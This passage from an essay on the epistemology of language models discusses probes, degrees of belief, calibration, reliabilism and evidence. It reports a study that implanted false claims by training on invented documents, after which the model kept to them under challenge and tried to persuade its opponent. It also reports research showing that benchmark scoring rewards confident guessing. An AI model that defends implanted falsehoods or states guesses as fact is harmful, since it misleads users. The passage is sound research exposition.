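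Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge and compare it to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in that state usually recognise the word when they hear it, and the models could do this to some extent. When the researchers supplied an answer and asked whether it was true, the models' responses were a better guide to whether the answer was correct than their probability of producing that answer unprompted, but a worse guide than the researchers' trained probe. As with any probe, its success does not show that the models use the information. A state that never affects what a model writes is a poor candidate for a belief, however accurate it is.

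### Believing or going along

Experiments in which two answers compete give better evidence of use. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave models false claims, such as that the capital of France is New York, and asked for the right answer. As each model reasoned, the researchers copied its internal states into a separate run of the same model, which turned them into text. They counted how often each answer appeared and subtracted the false answer's share from the true answer's, so a positive difference means the true answer dominated.

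| What the prompt contained | Median difference in Gemma 3 27B | Median difference in Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A harmless mention, such as "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |

The models' internal states therefore varied with what the prompt claimed and who made the claim, not only with its wording. When the researchers strengthened one of the two answers inside a model, the model's final answer matched it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

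Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call these states beliefs, but they define a belief as whatever guides the model's response, whether or not the model takes it to be true. Someone who plays along with a friend's story is guided by the story without believing it. To distinguish belief from playing along, researchers need to see how the model responds when it has a reason to stop playing along.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 false claims, including one that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They implanted each claim in Llama 3.3 70B by stating it in a persuasive prompt, by editing the parts of the network that store the relevant fact, or by training the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true.

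They first checked how widely the model applied each claim. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend maintaining their equipment. Direct editing did badly on such tasks. Prompting and training on documents worked well, and the false temperature affected answers even when the questions didn't mention it.

The two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that its developers had just trained it on something false and asked it to say what it actually believed. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The model often abandoned the claim after prompting, but after training on documents it usually kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Training on documents, unlike prompting, also made the model's internal states for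 the claim resemble those for ordinary facts.

A later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tried to combine the two methods by training a model on documents that match whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than a prompt alone, but the model still gave up the claims more easily under pressure than one trained on documents about a single claim.

If a user's prompt says that Mongolia's capital is Karakorum and the model goes along with it, the model is probably doing something like supposing or pretending. Its answer "Ulaanbaatar" comes from training, and the model is more likely to keep that answer when challenged. But Slocum and colleagues measured the depth of a belief by how closely an implanted claim behaves like a fact the model learned in pretraining. Their experiment can show that the model treats the two alike, but someone who denies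 that models believe anything will say that neither is a belief.

Training on documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated the false law, it correctly identified it as false. Schwitzgebel's account fits this case well, since the model has some of the dispositions of a believer and lacks others.

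### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Interpretationists need to know whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict what it will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models. They used 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case had a yes-or-no fact that the model could not be sure of:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given some medical and personal details;
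- whether a certain player is the werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, given the conversation so far;
- which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

For every case, they asked for 16 separate responses. Three were judgements of how likely the fact was, and the other 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient. Twelve of the decisions varied the stakes, which were expressed in three equivalent forms. A model might be told to act if the probability was above 20%, offered a bet that wins four points or loses one, or told to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who only wants the best average result should act above the same probability in all three.

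Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the fact holds. For each decision j, the chance that the model says yes is given by

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and βⱼ is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The chance of "yes" is exactly one half when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, which is the decision's threshold. The size of βⱼ determines how sharply behaviour changes there. With a threshold of 20% and βⱼ = 2, for example, a model with z = 0.1 would say yes about 16% of the time, and one with z = 0.3 about 75% of the time. When the model states a probability, the formula lets its answer vary randomly around z.

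The formula would fail if a model's responses to different questions were largely unrelated, because no single number could then predict them. The researchers estimated α and β for each decision from one set of cases. In new cases, they worked out z from some of the model's responses and used it to predict the rest.

For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a measure called concordance), compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

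In a harder test, the researchers predicted decisions in a form or domain they had left out when fitting the formula. They used the same α and β for every decision and took the threshold from the instructions. The predictions stayed accurate for the best models but got worse for weaker ones. Weaker models also tended to need a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models, so the instability that worried Goldstein and Levinstein seems to shrink as models improve, at least in decisions of this kind.

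Smolin and Wilder also examined how reasoning affects a model's degree of belief. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times without stating a probability. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times and asked for a probability, which gave 25 answers per case. About half of the variation in these answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. The same weights can therefore lead to different degrees of belief about the same patient, depending on what the model wrote first. But answers from one line of reasoning helped to predict answers from another, so the weights also have a stable influence.

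For an interpretationist, this is strong evidence that capable models have degrees of belief about such cases. But a simple medical calculator that works out a patient's risk and compares it with a threshold would also fit the formula, perhaps perfectly. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator has only one use, while the models gave coherent responses about patients, games and experiments. A representationalist will still ask whether anything in the network corresponds to z. Smolin and Wilder leave that question open, and acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

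### Can anyone measure a model's confidence?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, raised doubts about such measurements before Smolin and Wilder's study. They argue that scientists who say a model is 75% confident of something are literally attributing a credence to it, a mental state that helps to cause behaviour. They find it plausible that models have credences, but they do not think anyone has shown it. Even a successful truth probe is not enough, because a model might have some other attitude that happens to vary with truth. For example, if it *wanted* true sentences to be true more than it wanted false ones to be true, a probe could pick up that desire.

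They also find problems with each of the three usual ways of measuring credences. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is. But each token comes from a random draw, so a single reply of "75%" is partly due to chance.

Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. The result then depends on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. If the network gives token k a raw score xₖ, the probability of that token at temperature T is

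pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T).

If a model can answer only "yes" or "no" and says "yes" 75% of the time at temperature 1, it will say "yes" 90% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 63% at temperature 2. Its credence, if it has one, should not depend on a setting outside the network. Keeling and Street suggest using temperature 1, the usual value in training, but they say nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match a credence even at that temperature.

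The third method takes a credence directly from the probabilities of the next token. But these are probabilities of words, while a credence is about a proposition. Suppose a model is asked whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "Sure" 0.15, "Probably" 0.12 and "No" 0.05, with the rest going to irrelevant words. Its credence might be 0.60, or 0.75 if "Sure" counts as well. If only clear answers count, it might be 0.75 divided by their total of 0.80, or about 0.94. None of these figures includes "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition. Rewording the question may also change all the numbers.

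Smolin and Wilder avoid some of these problems. They used a temperature of 1 and treated each response as an imperfect sign of z rather than as the credence itself, which let them check how good each sign was. For the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the available responses. This is good evidence that the stated probability carries information about how the model will act, despite the random draws.

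The objection about causes remains. Keeling and Street distinguish credences that help to produce behaviour from credences that an observer infers from an agent's choices, as economists often do. Smolin and Wilder infer z from the model's choices. To show that z also helps to produce behaviour, researchers would have to find a state in the network that matches z, change it, and see whether all 16 responses shift together.

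### Can there be knowledge without belief?

Even if models have no beliefs, they might still know things. Radford argued that Albert, a quiz contestant who thinks he is guessing, has knowledge without belief. Albert does not trust his answers, but he gets so many dates right that he must have learned them once and not forgotten them.

A model that answers "Ulaanbaatar" and then gives a confidence of only 30% would be in a similar position. Whether either has a belief depends on what belief is. A representationalist can say that Albert has a stored state that guides his answer, but is wrong about how reliable it is. If that is enough for Albert to have a belief, a similar state might be enough for a model. For a dispositionalist, Albert is a mixed case, since he gives the right date but would probably not bet much on it.

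Radford's argument gives less support to the claim that models know the hidden facts Gekhman and colleagues found. Albert produces the right answers but doubts them. In the extreme cases, the models never produced the right answer, so there was no record of success to suggest that they knew it. Any evidence that they knew these facts came only from the probe.

Even without the belief condition, storing a fact would not be enough for knowing it, since an atlas stores the capital of Mongolia but does not know it. Radford's case is persuasive because Albert learned the dates and can still draw on what he learned. A model acquired "Ulaanbaatar" in training and can draw on it in many tasks, so it is more like Albert than the atlas. Whether it knows the capital would then depend less on whether it has a belief than on whether training is a good enough way to get the answer right.

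## Are reliable answers justified?

In 1979, the American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out an influential view, now called process reliabilism, that how a belief was formed determines whether it is justified. If he was right, a model could be justified in believing that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia even if it could not defend the belief, provided that its training was a reliable way of forming true beliefs.

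### Goldman's theory

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, described cases in which a belief cannot be false but is still unjustified. In one, Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth, but his belief is unjustified because he reached it through hopelessly muddled reasoning. Goldman observed that people regard beliefs as unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, which often lead to error. They regard beliefs as justified when they come from perception, memory or careful reasoning, which mostly lead to true beliefs. He concluded that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs.

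A belief can be more or less justified, because the process that produced it can be more or less reliable. A man who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing he saw one than a man who glimpsed it from far away. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman gave no minimum success rate, because he thought the everyday idea of justification was vague on this point.

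Some processes, such as reasoning, start from other beliefs. Good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions, so a false conclusion doesn't show that the reasoning was bad. Goldman therefore required these processes to be only conditionally reliable, meaning that they usually produce true beliefs when the beliefs they start from are true. For the resulting belief to be justified, the starting beliefs must be justified too.

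This is probably the easiest account of justification for a machine to satisfy. Goldman defined a process as an operation that turns inputs into beliefs, and it need not be conscious. He counted only operations inside the believer's nervous system, which a model does not have. But his reason was that justification depends on how well a believer handles the information that reaches it, and a network can also handle information well or badly. He did not require believers to know that their processes are reliable, since he wanted to allow for justified beliefs in animals, small children and adults who have forgotten their evidence. Someone who learned a fact from a good source years ago may still be justified in believing it after forgetting the source. A model that answers "Ulaanbaatar" is in a similar position, since its weights changed in response to many sentences about Mongolia, most of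 which it could not reproduce.

The theory assumes that there is a belief to justify, but anyone who doubts that models have beliefs can still ask whether their answers come from a reliable process. In pretraining, that process starts from text rather than from anything the model already believed, so conditional reliability is not enough. The whole process, from text to answer, has to produce mostly true answers. It can do so only on subjects where the writers were mostly right, such as the capital of Mongolia.

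### Which success rate counts?

A reliable process is one with a high success rate, but a single answer belongs to many types of process at once. Suppose a model has these success rates, which are invented for illustration:

| Type of answer | Share that are right (invented) |
|---|---|
| Answers about capitals | 99% |
| Answers about little-known facts | 60% |
| All answers | 85% |

The answer "Ulaanbaatar" belongs to all three types. If justification required a success rate of 80%, the answer would be justified as an answer about capitals but not as an answer about a little-known fact. A type can also be as narrow as "answers to this question in this conversation", which has only one member. Because that answer is right, the type's success rate is 100%, and any lucky guess classified this narrowly would also count as the product of a perfectly reliable process.

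Goldman raised this difficulty himself. In 1998 the American philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman developed it into what is now called the generality problem. In their main example, Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process she used can be described as eyesight or as identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and each of these types of process has its own success rate. Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists need a principled way to choose a single type for each belief, and that nobody had found such a way.

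Goldman tentatively suggested that the relevant types of process should not depend on subject matter. If they could, and the Pope were infallible, "believing whatever the Pope asserts" would be a perfectly reliable process, and Goldman did not think that this alone would justify the resulting beliefs. His suggestion works badly for language models because it rules out "answers about capitals" and leaves something like "recalling facts from the weights", which also covers the birthdays of obscure people. The answer about Mongolia would then be no better justified than a made-up birthday.

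In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) show how far success rates can differ between subjects. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer questions and state its confidence. Its average confidence was about 92% on science questions, trivia and school mathematics problems alike. With no supporting evidence in the prompt, it got 73% of the science questions right, 94% of the trivia and 24% of the mathematics, so an average of the three would not describe its accuracy on any of them.

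Many reliabilists reply that psychologists should identify the relevant types of process by finding which mechanism produced a belief. Researchers can look for such mechanisms inside a network, and might find that it retrieves a fact that appeared thousands of times in its training data differently from one that appeared once. This difference would separate capitals from obscure birthdays without defining the types by subject matter. But people can describe any mechanism more broadly or more narrowly, so the problem remains in a milder form.

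Another reply is that the right type depends on why someone is asking. A diplomat who only wants to know capitals needs the success rate for capitals, while a company that plans to use a model for all kinds of questions needs an overall rate. This is sensible advice, but as a theory of justification it implies that the same answer can be justified relative to the diplomat and unjustified relative to the company. The choice of type makes little difference for Ulaanbaatar, because "answers about capitals" and "answers about facts that many texts repeat" both have high success rates. Both are also more natural types than "little-known facts", which groups things that the model learned in very different ways.

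### Calibration

Researchers can also sort answers by the confidence the model attaches to them. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it states a confidence of 90%, about 60% of the time when it states 60%, and so on. To measure how far it falls short, they usually divide its answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) · |aₖ − cₖ|,

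where N is the total number of answers, nₖ is the number in group k, aₖ is the share of that group that are right, and cₖ is the group's average confidence. Here is an invented example with 200 answers:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 90 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| 75% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
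| 55% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 0.15 | 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.030 |

The calibration error is 0.10. This model is overconfident in every group, but its confidence is still informative because its higher-confidence answers are more often right.

A model can be well calibrated without being reliable. If a model is right half the time and its stated confidence is always 50%, its calibration error is zero, but no reliabilist would call its answers justified. Calibration is useful because it lets people pick out the reliable answers. If a model is right 95% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, then "answers given with 95% confidence" is a reliable type, even if the model's answers as a whole are not reliable.

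Calibration only helps a user who finds out how confident the model is. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a model that gives 50 answers with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it states every answer as fact, so a user who trusts them all will be wrong 30% of the time.

### Why models state falsehoods

Language models often state falsehoods instead of answering that they don't know, which is puzzling if they have some information about how likely they are to be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to both pretraining and post-training.

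Their argument about pretraining compares producing a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose this judge faces an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate when producing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V| / |E| − δ.

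Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ is a simple measure of how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V| / |E| is tiny. Pretraining also tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much probability to the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would lower its training loss, and training makes such changes. A model that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones will therefore often produce wrong ones.

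This applies even if the training text contains no errors. Grammar follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities are different because the text repeats them many times. In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that models rarely get them wrong.

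A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make such errors, so they are not inevitable in every system. Post-training could make a model more likely to admit when it doesn't know, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a model with even a 1% chance of being right will score higher on average by guessing. DeVilling also blames the human raters used in post-training, because they tend to prefer confident, complete answers.

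A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from answering. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold t and setting L = t / (1 − t). Answering is then better than "I don't know" only if

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t) > 0.

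Multiplying both sides by (1 − t) gives p − pt − t + pt > 0, which simplifies to p > t. For thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. For a model that is 60% sure, the expected score from answering is 0.2 points when the penalty is 1 and −0.6 points when it is 3.

### How often current models are wrong

In their later paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, such as which years the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. They also tried a simple remedy in which each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and gave no answer if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the scores the researchers report with and without a one-point penalty.

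| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with comparison | Wrong, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered even without the remedy, while the other three models answered nearly all of them. A reliabilist cares about the share of a model's answers that are right. Comparing two answers raised that share from about 72% to 87% for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 53% to 75% for GPT-5. But it also lowered every model's total number of right answers, so a developer who judged models by that total would reject the remedy.

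The researchers also told the models in advance how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 once the prompt stated the penalty, so it could adjust to the penalty to some extent. But with penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" every time. They were badly overconfident on questions of this kind. Developers have since released much stronger models, and we can infer little from these results about answers on capitals. But the results show why a success rate on one subject should not be used to support answers on another.

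### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Guesswork is one of Goldman's examples of an unreliable process, so it matters whether anything inside a model separates guessing from remembering. The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin also studied how it decides whether to answer a question about a person. They compared Michael Jordan, the basketball player, with Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, and found roughly this mechanism:

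1. When a user asks the assistant a question, features that favour declining to answer are active by default.
2. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress the ones for declining. The model then answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball.
3. An unfamiliar name leaves the features for declining active, and the model replies that it does not know who Michael Batkin is.

When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model made up a fact about Batkin instead of declining to answer. It also makes similar mistakes without such interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers think the model recognised his name, which suppressed the features for declining, although it could not recall any of his papers.

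This mechanism gives reliabilists a better way to sort answers into types than subject matter does. It also has an obvious weakness, because a model can recognise a name without having the fact the user wants. "Mongolia" is a familiar name, and the training text repeated many times that Ulaanbaatar is its capital, so the model both recognises the name and recalls the fact. When a question asks for an obscure detail about somebody famous, the model may recognise the name but not have the detail. Its reply may then be a guess that passed the same check as a recalled fact, and a user who sees only the text cannot tell which it is.

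### Questions nobody could have memorised

A critic could say that a model's record on capitals only shows that it has stored the answers. Forecasting tournaments test models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran one in early 2026 with questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Contestants gave probabilities for the possible outcomes, and Metaculus scored them once the outcomes were known. A team of ten professional forecasters competed on 99 of the questions against a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, which could not see the professionals' forecasts.

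The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points per question, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won they often won by more. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led the next tournament by only 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935, so a gap at least this large would be very common if the teams were equally good). In the four earlier tournaments, in 2024 and 2025, their lead had ranged from 8.9 to about 20 points. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked individual people and bots together.

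Other evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion, though people dispute it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The institute acknowledges that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the news behind the movement means little. It also cites reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters had won by a large margin, but the two 2026 tournaments no longer show such a margin.

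None of these systems could have memorised the outcomes. But the bots' success isn't due to a language model alone. The winning bot in the spring tournament searched the news in several ways, ran more than once and combined the results. The choice of process matters here too, since Wilson found that the ten best bots together nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed them by about 12 points per question.

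Goldman's theory needs adjusting to cover forecasts, because a forecast of 70% is not simply true or false. A reliabilist could require a process whose probabilities score well over many questions. By that standard, anyone who thinks reliability alone justifies the professionals' forecasts should accept that it also justifies those of the best bots. Someone who thinks only the professionals' forecasts are justified must think that something besides their record justifies them.

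### The clairvoyant and Mr Truetemp

The American philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability is not enough to justify a belief. He imagined Norman, a clairvoyant who is perfectly reliable about certain subjects but has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has the power. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. His clairvoyance produced the belief, which is true, but he has nothing else to support it. BonJour held that the belief is unjustified because, from Norman's own point of view, it is no better than a hunch.

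Keith Lehrer, another American philosopher, published a similar case in 1990. A surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a man called Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. Truetemp has no idea where these thoughts come from and has never compared them with a thermometer. When he thinks it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer denied that he knows it. *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz, 2006) counts clairvoyance and generality among the three most important problems for Goldman's theory.

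A language model looks like Truetemp. Engineers gave it a mechanism that produces correct answers, but it cannot observe that mechanism working. If Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, perhaps the model doesn't know the capital of Mongolia, however often it answers correctly.

Reliabilists have a reply that goes back to Goldman's original paper. He described Jones, whose parents tell him, falsely but convincingly, that he had amnesia as a child and that his memories of being seven are mostly inventions. Jones ignores them and goes on trusting his memories, which are accurate. Goldman thought these beliefs were unjustified, even though memory is reliable, because Jones could have thought about what his parents said and would then have given the beliefs up. He therefore added the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led him to drop the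 belief. Reliabilists can apply this to Norman, who would probably have doubted his belief about the President if he had asked himself how he could know it.

The same condition divides a model's answers in a plausible way. Goldman expected believers only to do such things as recall the evidence they already have and think about what it implies, not to gather more. Answering a question twice and comparing the answers is roughly that kind of process, since it uses nothing outside the model. It would have led Gemini 3 Pro to withhold most of its wrong answers and some right ones, just as Jones would have lost some true beliefs by listening to his parents. On Goldman's revised theory, all the answers it would have withheld are unjustified, including the right ones. A model would almost certainly answer "Ulaanbaatar" both times, so it would not withhold that answer.

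The condition does not deal with every case like Truetemp's, because someone can add that he reflected carefully and found no reason to distrust his thoughts about the temperature. Goldman offered another explanation when he discussed a world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking is reliable. People may still refuse to call the resulting beliefs justified, he suggested, because they judge by the processes they believe are reliable in the real world. Those processes do not include clairvoyance or secret implants. If this is why people deny that Norman and Truetemp are justified, they may become more willing to call a model's answers justified as they get used to its being right.

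But Goldman was explaining why people make these judgements, and BonJour could accept the explanation and still think the judgement about Norman is correct. BonJour holds that justified believers need grounds that they can access themselves. The President's presence in New York doesn't give Norman such grounds, and neither does a long run of successes he hasn't noticed.

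## Does a model have reasons for its answers?

BonJour's view that believers need grounds they can access is called internalism. Internalists often defend it with a thought experiment in which a demon gives a woman all the experiences and apparent memories of someone living an ordinary life. Her senses are unreliable, and almost everything she believes about her surroundings is false. Internalists say she is still as justified as her ordinary counterpart, because she has the same grounds for her beliefs. A language model seems to be in the opposite position, since it is usually right about capital cities but may have no grounds it can access.

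### Having evidence and using it

Conee and Feldman, who developed the generality problem, had proposed their own theory of justification, evidentialism, in 1985. On this view, a person is justified in believing something if and only if believing it fits the evidence the person has at the time.

Someone can have good evidence for a belief but hold it for another reason. Suppose a detective has found the butler's fingerprints on the knife but believes the butler is guilty only because he dislikes the man. The belief fits the detective's evidence, but he holds it for a bad reason. Conee and Feldman therefore said that a belief is well founded only if the person holds it on the basis of evidence that it fits. Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it.

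On a causal account of basing, the evidence must cause or sustain the belief. On another account, it can be enough that the believer recognises the evidence as good support. Lehrer defended something like the second view with the case of a lawyer who believes his client is innocent because of a tarot reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated but sound argument for the client's innocence. He recognises that the argument is good, but only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer thought the lawyer knows his client is innocent. Defenders of the causal account usually deny this.

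On the causal account, researchers can investigate basing in a language model by experiment, since they can study what produces an answer. The other account also requires the model to appreciate that its reason supports its answer. Millière and Buckner describe a similar requirement, proposed by the philosopher Paul Boghossian, that people infer a conclusion only if they take their premises to justify it. Many philosophers find this too demanding because it would exclude unconscious reasoning and animal reasoning.

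### What could the evidence for "Ulaanbaatar" be?

A model that copies "Ulaanbaatar" from a web page has obvious evidence, because the page is in its context window. When the answer comes from its weights, the model can no longer consult the sentences that shaped them. People forget their sources too, and evidentialists usually reply that a person who remembers a fact still has some evidence for it, because the fact comes to mind with confidence, as something remembered. A model would need some counterpart to this experience to have evidence in the same way.

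Cappelen and Dever consider the objection that models are cut off from the world because they have no senses, and so have no evidence, justification or knowledge. A sceptic might add that models have only testimony and cannot compare it with anything else. Cappelen and Dever reply that someone who doubts one piece of testimony can look for more. The sceptic may instead want models to step outside all their evidence and compare it with the world itself, but people can't do that either.

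They also point out that models can support their answers. When they asked ChatGPT whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, its answer included the band's distorted guitars, its taboo subjects and its influence on groups such as the Ramones. This appears to be a justification, not merely the output of a reliable mechanism.

Sometimes the source of a model's evidence is clear. If a user tells ChatGPT the colour of her car and later asks for it, its evidence is what she said. Cappelen and Dever then ask what its evidence is that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. It is tempting to answer that the training text told it so, but they find this too simple for three reasons:

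- A model does not understand English while it is being trained, and a text cannot tell anything to someone who does not understand it.
- Models know many things that their training text does not contain.
- They reject many things that it does contain.

The point about English is strongest at the start of pretraining. Well before pretraining ends, the network can continue English text sensibly, so it may process a sentence about Mongolia that appears late in training much as it would process a user's message. But a person can accept or doubt testimony, whereas pretraining makes the network more likely to produce the sentence whether or not the network has any grounds to trust it.

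Cappelen and Dever still think the training text is part of the justification, because it is how a model makes contact with the world. They compare learning through language to "wearing gloves to get a better grip". They call their rough account of how models form beliefs "Saying-to-Believing". On this account, training disposes a model to say that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and the model believes this because it is disposed to say it. They suggest that this disposition is also the model's evidence for the belief.

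Cappelen and Dever support this with an analogy. English speakers can tell at once that "Uranium slither quickly and under proper sufficiency or" is ungrammatical, usually without being able to state the rule it breaks. Their evidence is how the sentence strikes them, which comes from a faculty trained by exposure to language. If that counts as evidence for people, perhaps a model's disposition to continue a text in a certain way counts as evidence for the model. More boldly, they suggest that the disposition may be a kind of perception that people lack, with which the model looks to see what the capital of Mongolia is. They allow that the disposition may be evidence only in an extended sense.

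The analogy with grammar has a weakness. English speakers' judgments partly determine what counts as grammatical English, but a model's disposition to write "Ulaanbaatar" does not make that city the capital of Mongolia. Perception is a better comparison in this respect, because its accuracy also depends on facts that are independent of it.

A more serious difficulty is that a model that makes up a birthday is also disposed to give that answer. Cappelen and Dever could reply that some dispositions are stronger evidence than others. A model would name Ulaanbaatar as Mongolia's capital nearly every time, but it might spread its probability over many different birthdays. A reliabilist would be satisfied if the stronger dispositions usually produce correct answers. An internalist would also want to know whether the model can tell how strong its dispositions are. A disposition could produce an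 answer without the model noticing anything the way a person notices that a sentence sounds wrong.

Millière and Buckner report a broader objection from Stoljar and Zhang, who argue that a model's evidence is entirely about words. Nothing about bananas follows from the fact that the word "bananas" is likely to appear at a certain point in a text. Since thinkers have to be at least roughly rational, Stoljar and Zhang conclude that models cannot think about bananas, though they may think about words. The argument assumes that models start only from facts about language. If a model has internal states about Mongolia, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, it may be able to reason from those instead.

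### How confidence responds to evidence

When the evidence is in the prompt, researchers can change it and see how the model responds. Kim and colleagues did this using three rules from Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of probability. If H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence, then

- E supports H if P(H | E) > P(H);
- E counts against H if P(H | E) < P(H); and
- E is irrelevant to H if P(H | E) = P(H).

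They gave the models questions with different kinds of evidence and asked for an answer and a confidence. For conflicting evidence, they replaced every sentence of the good evidence with one that contradicted it. For irrelevant evidence, they used the evidence for a different question. They also wrote "coincidental" evidence, which reaches the right answer by a guess, a vague memory or faulty reasoning. These are the results for GPT-4o on 200 questions from each set:

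| Evidence in the prompt | Science: average confidence | Science: right | Mathematics: average confidence | Mathematics: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% | 92.4% | 24% |
| Good | 98.6% | 91.5% | 99.1% | 97% |
| About half of the good evidence | 94.8% | 82% | 96% | 77.4% |
| Good, plus some contradictions | 97.7% | 90.5% | 95.7% | 96% |
| Conflicting | 87.5% | 67.5% | 88.3% | 16.5% |
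| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70% | 89% | 19.5% |
| Coincidental | 90.2% | 88% | 83% | 54% |

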